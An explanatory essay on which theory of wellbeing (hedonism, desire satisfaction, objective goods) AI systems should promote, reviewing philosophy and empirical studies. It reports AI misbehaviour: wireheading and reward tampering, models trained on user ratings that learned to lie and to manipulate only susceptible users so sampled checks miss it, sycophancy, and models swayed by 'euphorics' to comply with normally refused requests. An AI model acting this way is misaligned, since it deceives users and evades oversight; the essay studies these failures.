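# Hedonism, desire satisfaction or objective goods: which wellbeing should AI promote?

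## What are the three theories, and why would an AI need one?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what it consists of, and now usually sort the answers into three theories. Hedonism is the view that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain and nothing else. Desire satisfaction theory, also called preference satisfaction theory, is the view that wellbeing is getting what one wants. Objective goods theory, or objective list theory, is the view that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

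The disagreement matters to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to benefit users, because someone has to decide what counts as a benefit. Dan Hendrycks compares the three theories with this question in mind in *Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics*, a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco.

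The words "for that person" set wellbeing apart from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps, while it remains an open question whether giving made the giver's own life better. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2020) also distinguishes what causes people to be better off from what is good for them in itself. Clean water makes people better off and house fires make them worse off, but only through their effects. Supporters of all three theories can agree that clean water matters, but they disagree about the end it serves. That end matters for AI because a machine built to supply a means will keep supplying it after it has stopped helping.

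### Where the three theories come from

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of self-interest into Hedonistic, Desire-Fulfilment and Objective List theories. Heathwood calls this division the orthodox one today. It is partly an accident of history, because Western philosophers mostly argued for or against hedonism until desire theories emerged as a rival, largely in the later nineteenth century. Parfit did not choose among the three, but Heathwood suspects he was most drawn to a hybrid theory that combines subjective and objective elements.

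The case for hedonism rests on the difficulty of seeing how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. Hendrycks gives the example of people who love literature and think studying the classics is valuable for its own sake. If they saw proof that the reading made them less happy than they would be without it, they might stop valuing it, which would suggest that they had valued the pleasure all along. But they might also go on valuing it. Even if they all stopped, the example would show only that a benefit requires enjoyment, and hedonists need the stronger claim that a benefit consists of enjoyment alone.

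Preference satisfaction theory handles the experience machine, a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974, better than hedonism does. The machine would give people whatever experiences they valued most, without their knowing that they were on it. Someone who wanted to write a great novel would feel as if they were writing one, but their desire would go unmet because there would be no novel. This explains why plugging in seems like a bad choice. The theory's defenders also object to objective lists. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could themselves be well or badly off, explains that something on the list could add to your wellbeing even if it left you "utterly cold and uninterested". Economists adopted preferences because choices can be observed, while pleasure is hard to measure, but this convenience is not evidence that the theory is true.

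The best argument for objective goods is about why people want what they want. Parfit uses the example of deception. A desire theorist thinks that deception is bad for people because they do not want it, whereas an objective list theorist thinks that people do not want it because it is bad for them. The second view does seem closer to how people regard their own wants. They want to write a great novel, for example, because they think it worth writing. Parfit also cites John Rawls's example of a man who prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he knows that he could do great and useful work in applied mathematics. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, the counting could be the better life for him. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the disagreement as a basic difference in intuitions.

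Objective lists have the most supporters among academic philosophers. Of the 967 respondents who answered the wellbeing question in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 53% accepted or leaned toward an objective list, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% "hedonism/experientialism". Respondents could back more than one theory, and about a quarter gave some other answer, including combinations. "Experientialism" covers people who think that only experiences matter but that pleasure is not the only good kind, so strict hedonists may be fewer than 13%. Supporters of objective lists also did not have to agree on which goods belong on the list.

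### Each theory as a goal

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), written at the AI company DeepMind, Iason Gabriel expects such agents to be easier to align with moral theories on which people should also maximise something. Writing each theory of wellbeing as something to maximise would at least show how much a programmer would still have to fill in.

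For hedonism the quantity is a sum over the moments $t$ of a life:

$$W = \sum_t (p_t - q_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the amount of pleasure at a moment and $q_t$ the amount of pain. Parfit finds no feeling common to the pleasures of satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and reading a tragedy, so it is unclear what $p_t$ measures. He proposes treating an experience as a pleasure to the extent that the person wants it while having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A system that measured pleasant feeling would count his refusal as a loss to him, while one that used Parfit's measure would count it as a gain.

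How to add up pleasures is also contentious. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured pleasures by intensity and duration alone. By that measure, the faint pleasures of an oyster that lived long enough would add up to more than those of a rich human life of eighty years. John Stuart Mill added quality as a third dimension to avoid such results, but this may introduce a value other than pleasure. A simple sum also ignores order, so a life that starts badly and improves scores the same as one with the same pleasures in reverse.

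For preference satisfaction the sum runs over a person's preferences:

$$W = \sum_i s_i x_i$$

The strength of preference $i$ is $s_i$, and $x_i$ is $+1$ if the person gets what they want and $-1$ if not. This is close to what Parfit calls a Summative theory. It doesn't specify which preferences to count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of the recovery that follows. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so Parfit would count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since a fan whose team wins seems to have gained something. The theory also leaves open what a preference is. *AI Wellbeing* reports Heathwood's view that genuine attraction to a thing contributes to wellbeing, while a mere disposition to pursue it does not. A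 record of someone's choices will not always show which of the two led to them.

Parfit's main case against the formula involves an addictive drug. One injection leaves you with an extremely strong desire, every morning, for another. The doses are free, always available, and neither pleasant nor painful. You would rather not be an addict, but that preference is weaker than all the morning desires combined. Since you can fulfil every one of them, the formula implies that addiction benefits you. Parfit answers by counting only "global" preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, as a whole. That gives the right result about the drug, but it abandons the simple sum over everything a person wants.

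For objective goods the sum runs over the items on a list:

$$W = \sum_k w_k g_k$$

Each $g_k$ is how much of good $k$ the person has, and $w_k$ is its weight, which is negative for bad things. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The bad things include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. The items, units and weights are all open to debate. So is adding the goods together, because in a sum enough knowledge makes up for having no friends, and many people who believe in such lists would deny that. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a real index of this general kind. It combines life expectancy, education and the logarithm of national income per head, and its designers had to choose how to combine them.

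*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, treats the theories as complementary. On its account, virtues help people reach meaningful goals, reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness, and an AI that supports flourishing should encourage this cycle. How much weight each good gets hardly matters when the goods reinforce one another, but it does matter when a person can have more of one only by giving up some of another. A call for balance doesn't specify those weights.

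All three formulas cover a single life, and how to add up wellbeing across people is a separate question.

### Three chatbots and one lonely user

Hendrycks endorses none of the three outright. He concludes that preferences are important to wellbeing and useful for training AI, but "not a comprehensive solution". He suggests that AI might optimise a broad conception of happiness or wellbeing once people better understand what it means to be happy. He gives objective goods the least space, although that theory has the most support among philosophers. He introduces it briefly, says there is no space to discuss it in depth, and later spends a few paragraphs on it as an alternative that would rule out wireheading, which is producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain.

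To show that the choice matters in practice, Hendrycks describes how a chatbot might behave under each theory. Suppose a user, Nora, has moved to a new city, is lonely, and talks to a chatbot every evening.

A chatbot built on hedonism would offer Nora entertaining company, or else encourage decisions that give her the best balance of pleasure over pain in the long run. (The printed sentence says "pain over pleasure", evidently by mistake.) These policies can conflict, since the chatbot is fun tonight, while a choir might be awkward for a month but a delight for years. Hendrycks points out that pleasure and other goods often go together, since content that helps a person grow can be deeply enjoyable. But for a hedonist the choice depends entirely on the forecast, so if Nora were expected to be happiest talking to the chatbot for the rest of her life, there would be no reason to send her to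 the choir.

Under preference satisfaction, the chatbot's behaviour depends on which preferences its builders use. Nora comes back every night, and builders who go by revealed preferences, meaning what a person chooses, will conclude that she wants more of the same. They will probably track hours of use as a measurable proxy. Hendrycks warns that this can lead to streams of ephemeral content, an air of mystery, or a chatbot that turns distant after being friendly so that the user longs for the warmth to return. Nora's stated preferences, meaning what she says she prefers, might be different. She might say she wants to meet people, for instance. Her idealized preferences are what she would prefer if suitably informed. To serve those, the builders would have to work out what she would want if she knew how a year of such evenings would turn out.

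A chatbot that promotes objective goods would urge Nora to finish projects, learn things and develop her reasoning. Hendrycks connects this with Aristotle's idea of friendship as a shared pursuit of virtue, and suggests that such AIs might have meaningful friendships with humans. If a chatbot can be a friend, Nora's evenings already provide one of the goods on the list, but otherwise they provide a pleasant substitute that may crowd out real friendship. The builders can't determine whether a chatbot can be a friend just by putting friendship on the list.

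On most nights the three chatbots could all suggest that Nora ring her sister. They would differ if she asked whether the chatbot had missed her and it had no such feelings. A warm "yes" would please her, and if she never found out and nothing else came of it, a hedonist could not count the lie as bad for her. A preference theorist could, if Nora wants not to be deceived about this. On Parfit's sample list, being deceived is bad for her whatever she wants.

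### Could an AI just do what people ask?

There is a rival view on which an AI should follow its user's instructions or intentions and promote no theory of wellbeing. Its appeal is that nobody at an AI company has to decide what is good for Nora. Gabriel places it among six possible targets for alignment, in which the AI does:

- what I instruct it to do (instructions);
- what I intend it to do (expressed intentions);
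- what my behaviour reveals I prefer (revealed preferences);
- what I would want if I were rational and informed (informed preferences);
- what is best for me, objectively speaking (interest or wellbeing);
- what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it (values).

The entries on revealed and informed preferences are based on preference satisfaction theory. The entry on interest is close to objective goods theory, and Gabriel's examples include health, education, autonomy and social relationships. Pleasure has no separate entry.

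Literal instructions are a poor guide for an AI because people cannot say everything they mean. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. An agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but they can be incomplete. If Nora types "help me feel less lonely", she may not have decided whether she means tonight or this year. The AI then has to choose how to help. It could offer comforting chat, more of what she usually picks, or help with finding friends, which roughly match hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective goods. Gabriel adds that an AI working at superhuman speed may get no continuous direction, and would then need sound defaults.

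People can also clearly intend things that are bad for them. Suppose that Nora, after a quarrel, asks for a message that will end things with her last close friend. A purely obedient system writes it. If the system instead asks whether she would like to sleep on it, its builders have acted on some view of what is bad for her. Following informed preferences doesn't solve the problem because, as Gabriel notes in an allusion to David Hume, a rational and fully informed person can still have self-destructive aims. Builders could give the system a fixed list of harms never to assist with, which is workable, but that list is itself a short objective list of bad things.

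None of this justifies the chatbot in refusing Nora. Overriding people's choices for their own supposed good is paternalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so a person can hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with how others live. Gabriel likewise denies that interests settle the matter, since I am not entitled to steal even if stealing is in my interest. Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles that give users some direction over it within objective limits. Gabriel also thinks that people disagree about the core of wellbeing less than they seem to. If so, an AI that follows instructions needs only a partial theory, one that identifies serious harms well enough for the system to stop and ask. A system that acts for long periods without instructions needs a fuller theory,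 because it must choose among many harmless ways to spend someone's evening.

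## What goes wrong if an AI is told to make people happy?

An AI that promotes happiness needs a way to tell how happy people are. Calculating the hedonist's sum of pleasure minus pain would require a number for every moment, and no instrument provides one. Researchers have instead trained wellbeing functions, usually on human judgements, to score how good a situation is for people.

### Scoring pleasantness

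Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built an early wellbeing function for text. They paid online workers to write short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, judging as a typical person from the United States would. In one pair, the narrator eats either a sour apple or a sour laundry pod. In another, the narrator learns of a cancer diagnosis on a birthday or on a wedding day. Seven other workers re-ranked each set, and the researchers kept the sets on which a majority agreed, which left about 23,000 pairs.

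The researchers then trained language models to give each scenario $s$ a score $U(s)$. If people ranked $s_1$ as more pleasant than $s_2$, the training procedure minimised

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(U(s_1) - U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first scenario ranks higher. The loss $L$ is close to zero when the model scores $s_1$ far above $s_2$, and it grows when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The best model correctly ordered 81.9% of ordinary test pairs and 67.4% of pairs in a harder test with the easy examples filtered out. Guessing would get 50%.

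This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change it, so a score of zero does not mark the line between good and bad. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes how Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger. It gives the act a score of −6 and calls this negative wellbeing, but the score means only that the act ranks below anything with a higher score.

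The textbook also applies the function to a trolley problem, in which a train is heading for three people and the narrator can pull a lever to make it hit one person instead. Pulling the lever scores −4.6 and not pulling it scores −7.9, so

$$\sigma\big(-4.6 - (-7.9)\big) = \sigma(3.3) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3.3}} \approx 0.96$$

The scores imply a 96% chance that people would rank pulling the lever as more pleasant. That is high given that RoBERTa-large, the model that produced the scores, ordered only 62.9% of the hard pairs correctly. The researchers had also deliberately kept moral dilemmas out of the training data.

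The textbook concludes that pulling the lever increases wellbeing. But the workers ranked how pleasant each scenario was for the person in it, who in this case is standing beside the lever. The people on the tracks count only as far as their deaths upset that person. To measure everyone's wellbeing, the function would have to score all five people and combine the results. Other scores from the same model fit this narrower reading. Saving 1,000 lives scores 8.8 and saving a million scores 9.3, so the other 999,000 people add about half a point. Getting ten dollars from one's mother today rather than next month adds 1.5. Winning 100,000 dollars scores 15.2, well above saving a million lives. That may be a fair guess at how thrilled a lottery winner feels, but it is a poor measure of how much good someone has done.

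Hendrycks and colleagues also listed errors that the textbook leaves out. "My cup is half full" scores 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" scores −1.7, although the cup is the same. Winning 100,000 dollars scores higher than winning 101,101 dollars, which scores 11.5. The death of everyone on Earth scores higher than a severe car accident involving the narrator. The researchers attributed the last result to insensitivity to scale, although for the narrator alone, a sudden death might be less unpleasant than a crash.

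Small language models from 2019 made these mistakes, and a current chatbot would not prefer the smaller prize. Later models also rank things more consistently. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews a study that fitted a similar scale to the choices of 56 models and found that the larger models had more coherent rankings. But the models were ranking their own conversations, so this is only indirect evidence that they would judge human pleasures well.

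Videos are harder to rank than these percentages suggest. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) collected rankings of 26,670 short silent videos by pleasantness. The best model ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly, but it got the whole order right for only 44.6% of lists of three or four videos. The amount of joy each video evoked predicted the rankings just 51% of the time, while 27 emotions together predicted them 89.6% of the time. The dataset includes only comparisons on which at least eight of nine viewers agreed. A function trained this way learns what nearly everyone likes, and would reveal little about what Nora, the lonely chatbot user, likes in particular.

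Errors in the scoring function matter more when an AI searches for the highest score. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good for people, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top plan will score about 3.2 too high. With a million plans, it will score about 4.9 too high. A more capable system can consider more plans, so it will find more of the function's errors.

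### Electrodes and the experience machine

Even a function that measured pleasure perfectly would be dangerous to maximise. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. With the electrodes in certain places, rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour. Wireheading originally meant doing something similar to people, and the textbook extends the word to drugs.

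In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a powerful AI might pursue such a goal. An AI told to make us smile might paralyse our faces into permanent grins, and one told to make us happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. The grins miss the goal because a smile is only a proxy for happiness. The electrodes are a bigger problem for hedonists because, if they do make us happy, the AI has done what hedonism recommends.

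A maximiser would choose electrodes because an electrode could improve all of a person's waking moments at once. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom the textbook cites, estimates that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion such moments, each three seconds long. To improve them by ordinary means, an AI would have to help with jobs, friendships, health and much else, and it would often fail.

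Researchers also use "wireheading" for an AI that tampers with its own reward. Such a system might overwrite its wellbeing function's output, or feed the function false descriptions of ecstatic people. Actual people might then get nothing. Engineers could protect the reward signal to try to prevent this, but that would not stop an AI from putting electrodes in people, since the resulting pleasure would be real.

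Hedonists can question whether the electrodes would produce pleasure. Williams cites research finding that "liking" and "wanting" depend on different brain networks in mammals. The rats may have felt compelled to press the lever without enjoying it much. If so, hedonists would have no reason to favor that kind of stimulation. Even so, a capable AI would look for a kind that people did enjoy.

Nozick's experience machine avoids this difficulty because its users would have whatever experiences they valued most. Nozick thought people would still refuse to plug in. He argued that we want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If it would be bad for us to plug in, experience can't be all that matters to wellbeing.

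Hedonists can reply that people refuse for irrelevant reasons. They may worry that the machine will break down or that their children will need them, even though the thought experiment rules out such problems. Or they may prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this second explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked small groups of students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake and could now leave it. Among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 46% of those told nothing about their real lives and 50% of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

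Status quo bias therefore seems to explain some of the reluctance to plug in, but it can't explain all of it. If people cared only about experience and also disliked change, nearly everyone who knew nothing about their real life should have stayed in the machine. But about half chose to leave, with no promise of being happier. The prison result shows that people will give up reality to avoid something awful, which they could do even if they care about reality.

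Hedonists can also say that refusing the machine shows only what people want, and that people often want things that are bad for them. This reply is consistent, but it weakens part of hedonism's appeal, which is that everyone seems to value pleasure. A hedonist who dismisses what people value when they refuse the machine can't rely as much on what they value elsewhere.

These replies make hedonism more believable, but they also make a hedonist AI more frightening. If people refuse the machine only out of bias, an AI that maximised their happiness would have no reason to respect the refusal. It might hold back because forcing people would distress them, but it could avoid the distress by connecting them while they slept. Hedonists can still say that no one should be connected without consent, since a theory of wellbeing doesn't settle how to act. But that rule would need a basis other than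 the goal of happiness. The textbook's alternative is to put autonomy on a list of objective goods.

### A floor instead of a target

An AI could also use a wellbeing function to avoid hurting people while it does some other job. Hendrycks's textbook describes an "artificial conscience" for this purpose. A reinforcement learning agent estimates a value $Q(a)$ for each action $a$, which is roughly the reward it expects. The conscience subtracts a penalty $\gamma$ when the action's predicted wellbeing $U(a)$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

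$$Q'(a) = \begin{cases} Q(a) - \gamma & \text{if } U(a) < \tau \\ Q(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tried this in 25 text adventure games. They went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and graded harmful acts from 1 to 3. The games often encourage bad behaviour, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs were immoral. The researchers set the penalty for immoral actions, $\gamma$, to 10, which was large enough to work as a ban.

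Their main version replaced the wellbeing function with a classifier that predicted whether people would call an action clearly wrong. It reduced the average harm score from 3.13 to 1.90 per episode, and the agent completed almost as much of each game (3.64% instead of 3.68%). The wellbeing version reduced harm less, to 2.44, and completed 3.96%. However, it was better at preventing the gravest acts, such as murder, with a harm score of 0.040 for these acts compared with 0.054 for the main version. When the researchers gave the conscience the correct label for every action, harm fell to 0.13, so most of the main version's remaining harm came from misjudged actions rather than a weak penalty.

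A floor also makes small errors matter less. The difference between a half-full and a half-empty cup has no effect unless $\tau$ lies between the two scores. When the researchers instead penalised actions in proportion to the classifier's score, without a threshold, the agent did more harm and completed less of the games.

These agents completed less than 4% of the games, however, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a much better planner looked for harmful actions that the conscience had misclassified. The conscience's only input was also a short sentence such as "I press the button", so it could not take account of what the button did.

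To see why a floor gives an AI less reason to wirehead people, suppose Nora asks an assistant to get her out of the house more. Suppose also that $\tau$ is −5 and $\gamma$ is 10.

| Action | Task value $Q$ | Wellbeing $U$ | Adjusted value $Q'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a choir | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Frighten her into going out | 6 | −8 | −4 |
| Stimulate her pleasure centres | 0 | 50 | 0 |

An assistant that maximised $U$ would choose the electrodes, and one that maximised $Q$ would frighten her. With the conscience, the assistant would suggest the choir, because wellbeing above the floor gets no credit and the electrodes would not get her out of the house.

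But the floor does not forbid electrodes, because their wellbeing score is far above $\tau$. If the assistant's task were to make Nora happy, the electrodes would have the highest $Q$ and the conscience would not penalise them. And if she were in such pain that every ordinary action left her below the floor, stimulating her brain might be the only way to avoid the penalty. A floor works best for an AI whose main job is unrelated to maximising happiness.

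### Could the AI be the happy one?

An instruction to increase happiness also depends on who can be happy. The textbook points out that an AI might have preferences without feeling pleasure, so it could have wellbeing according to preference theorists but not hedonists. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing systems may already have wellbeing. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with files that record memories, plans and goals. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

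On many theories, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On these theories, the agent wanted a party, and if wellbeing is getting what one wants, a successful party was good for it. Other philosophers think desire involves a disposition to feel pleasure, and they could deny that the agent wanted anything. On an objective list theory, knowledge or achievement might be good for an AI, unless the list counts those goods only for conscious beings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that wellbeing does not require consciousness, so they would attribute it to more beings than most hedonists would.

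Hendrycks also discusses "super-beneficiaries", a term that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used in 2021 for digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. If such minds were possible, an AI that maximised total happiness might neglect humans and run as many copies of these minds as it could. Its builders could tell it to count only humans, but that would be unjust if the digital minds could suffer.

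A 2026 study from the Center for AI Safety, also called *AI Wellbeing*, tried to measure something like happiness in 56 current models. Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, showed each model pairs of transcripts, laid out as if it had taken part in both conversations, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted a scale to the answers and estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences, which the 2020 function lacked. Creative and intellectual work scored 1.32, conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards scored −1.63. An AI that tried to raise its own score would therefore avoid some of the people who most need help.

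Ren and colleagues then searched for inputs that would push a model's score as high as possible, which they called "euphorics". Some were texts about sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Others were images that look like static to humans, which the researchers made by repeatedly adjusting the pixels. After seeing such images, models reported being happier and wrote more cheerfully, and their abilities did not suffer. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Gioino's *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (2026) reports that models also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if promised more euphorics. Euphorics are close to wireheading, since they raise the score and leave everything else as it was.

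The study shows that models make fairly consistent choices about their conversations, and that one kind of input can shift their choices, reports and tone together. It does not establish that they feel pleasure, and the researchers say that today's systems are not necessarily conscious. Williams, who wrote his review on a fellowship at the same center, doubts that the evidence establishes even a state that works like pleasure without being felt. The models' ratings of their own happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, agreed only moderately with their choices (an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models). Models tended to end low-scoring conversations when they could, but the tendency was much stronger in some, and they might have been avoiding topics they had learned to treat as inappropriate. They might also have been playing a character, since asking which conversation made a model happier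 assumes that it can be happy. No one tested whether a model would act to change its own internal state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about measurement and proposes checking whether several measures agree and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Those checks could show that a state is stable and affects what a model does, but an unfelt state could also pass them. For now the euphorics are better evidence about preferences than about pleasure, because the researchers optimised them by asking models to choose between two options. A preference theorist could take those choices as some evidence of what is good for a model, while a hedonist would still need to know whether the model enjoyed anything.

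## What goes wrong if an AI is told to give people what they want?

An AI can learn what people choose by watching them, and what they say they prefer by asking them. Learning what they would prefer if suitably informed is harder, because nobody is fully informed, so the AI would have to guess.

### What people choose

The main technique for learning revealed preferences is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches how someone acts and works out what reward they seem to be after. This requires an assumption about how people get from values to choices. A common one is that they usually pick the best option but make random slips:

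$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{R(b)}}$$

Suppose an AI system infers what people value from their choices, using the model $P(a) \propto e^{R(a)}$, where $P(a)$ is the probability that a person chooses option $a$ and $R(a)$ is how much they value it. If a smoker smokes on 90% of the occasions when they could, the system will infer that smoking is worth $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ more to them than not smoking. If they have been trying to quit all year, this is wrong, and further observation will only strengthen the inference. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) use the smoker in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* to show that people depart from their own goals in systematic ways, while the model allows only for random departures.

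A programmer could add addiction to the model, but a contented smoker and an addict who wants to quit may leave the same record of choices. Lyngs and colleagues cite an argument by Stuart Armstrong and others that a programmer can't infer what someone values from their behaviour without assuming something about which choices are mistakes. Some mistakes are easy to spot. *Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics* points out that buying a faulty used car or losing at chess doesn't show that someone wanted to. But revealed preferences appeal partly because they seem to avoid paternalism, since nobody has to decide whether smoking is good for the smoker. They lose much of that appeal once a programmer has to decide which choices are mistakes.

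Hours of use are a cruder measure of what people choose. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot.

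Because the researchers randomly chose who stopped for two weeks, this is evidence that the break caused the change. But participants knew how long they had to abstain, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. The study also included only people who would give up AI for 40 dollars a week, so the results may not hold for people who value it more.

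Measuring loneliness also misses most of what matters under the three theories. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in participants' emotional state or in a broader measure of psychological wellbeing, so a hedonist has little reason to think the break helped. Time spent working did not change significantly either, but the researchers did not measure how much people got done or learned, so someone could have become slightly less lonely while falling further behind on a project they cared about.

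How much people used AI each day made no difference to how their loneliness changed. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) also found that time was a poor guide to wellbeing. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 users of its chatbot Claude in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with usage records. Time spent on Claude was barely related to life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge or people's sense of their own capability. How deliberately they used it was more closely related. But nobody assigned users to be deliberate, and people whose lives are going well may find it easier to be.

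What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how long they use it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the ChatGPT experiment, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Using chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing and less human contact. This is also a correlation, and people may turn to AI companions because they are becoming isolated. An AI that maximised hours of use would not distinguish companionship from other uses.

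### What people say they want

Asking people what they want helps with weakness of will. A smoker filling in a questionnaire will probably say that they want to quit, because they aren't facing the temptation to smoke at that moment. But people also adjust their answers to look good, for example by overstating their commitment to recycling, and they may not understand the options. The textbook's example is an app that asks whether it may use your location all the time or only while you have it open. To choose well, you would need to know how companies combine location data with other data, what a breach could expose and what the law allows. A system that treats your answer as a considered preference about privacy will often be wrong.

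Chatbots learn from stated preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several outputs and say which is best. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because raters judge each answer after reading it, a chatbot can win a comparison by manipulating the rater. Carroll, Foote and colleagues warn in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that this training can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

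In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to lie, for example by telling a user that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

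A milder version reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, one of several causes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the older rewards that had held sycophancy in check. Since the company changed several things at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed.

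Controlled experiments give better evidence that people like being agreed with. Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default settings. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one. The experiment covered a single conversation on a single subject and did not measure whether anyone handled their relationship better afterwards.

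Myra Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 2,400 people. Those who talked to an affirming AI became 25% more convinced that they were right than those who talked to a less agreeable one, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). They were also 10% less willing to apologise, repair the situation or change their behaviour. Yet they trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

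The same pattern appears in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might weaken users' grip on their own beliefs and decisions. Examples include confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, or writing a delicate personal message that the user apparently sends word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their grip in this way. These are correlations, and some users may have given a high rating simply because the message was good.

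Developers can reduce sycophancy. De la Rosa and Madisetti (2026) ran 1,280 simulated conversations in which users held delusional beliefs. They found that telling models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut affirmations of the delusions by 73.8%. But a developer who adds this instruction is going against users' ratings, and needs some reason to think that users are better off with a chatbot they like less.

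### What people would want if they knew more

One reason to give users a blunter chatbot could be that they would want it if they knew how flattery affected them. Someone who enjoys hearing that they were right in a quarrel with their sister may also want to stay close to her. An idealized preference is meant to settle such conflicts. It would not depend on false beliefs, weakness of will or how a question is worded.

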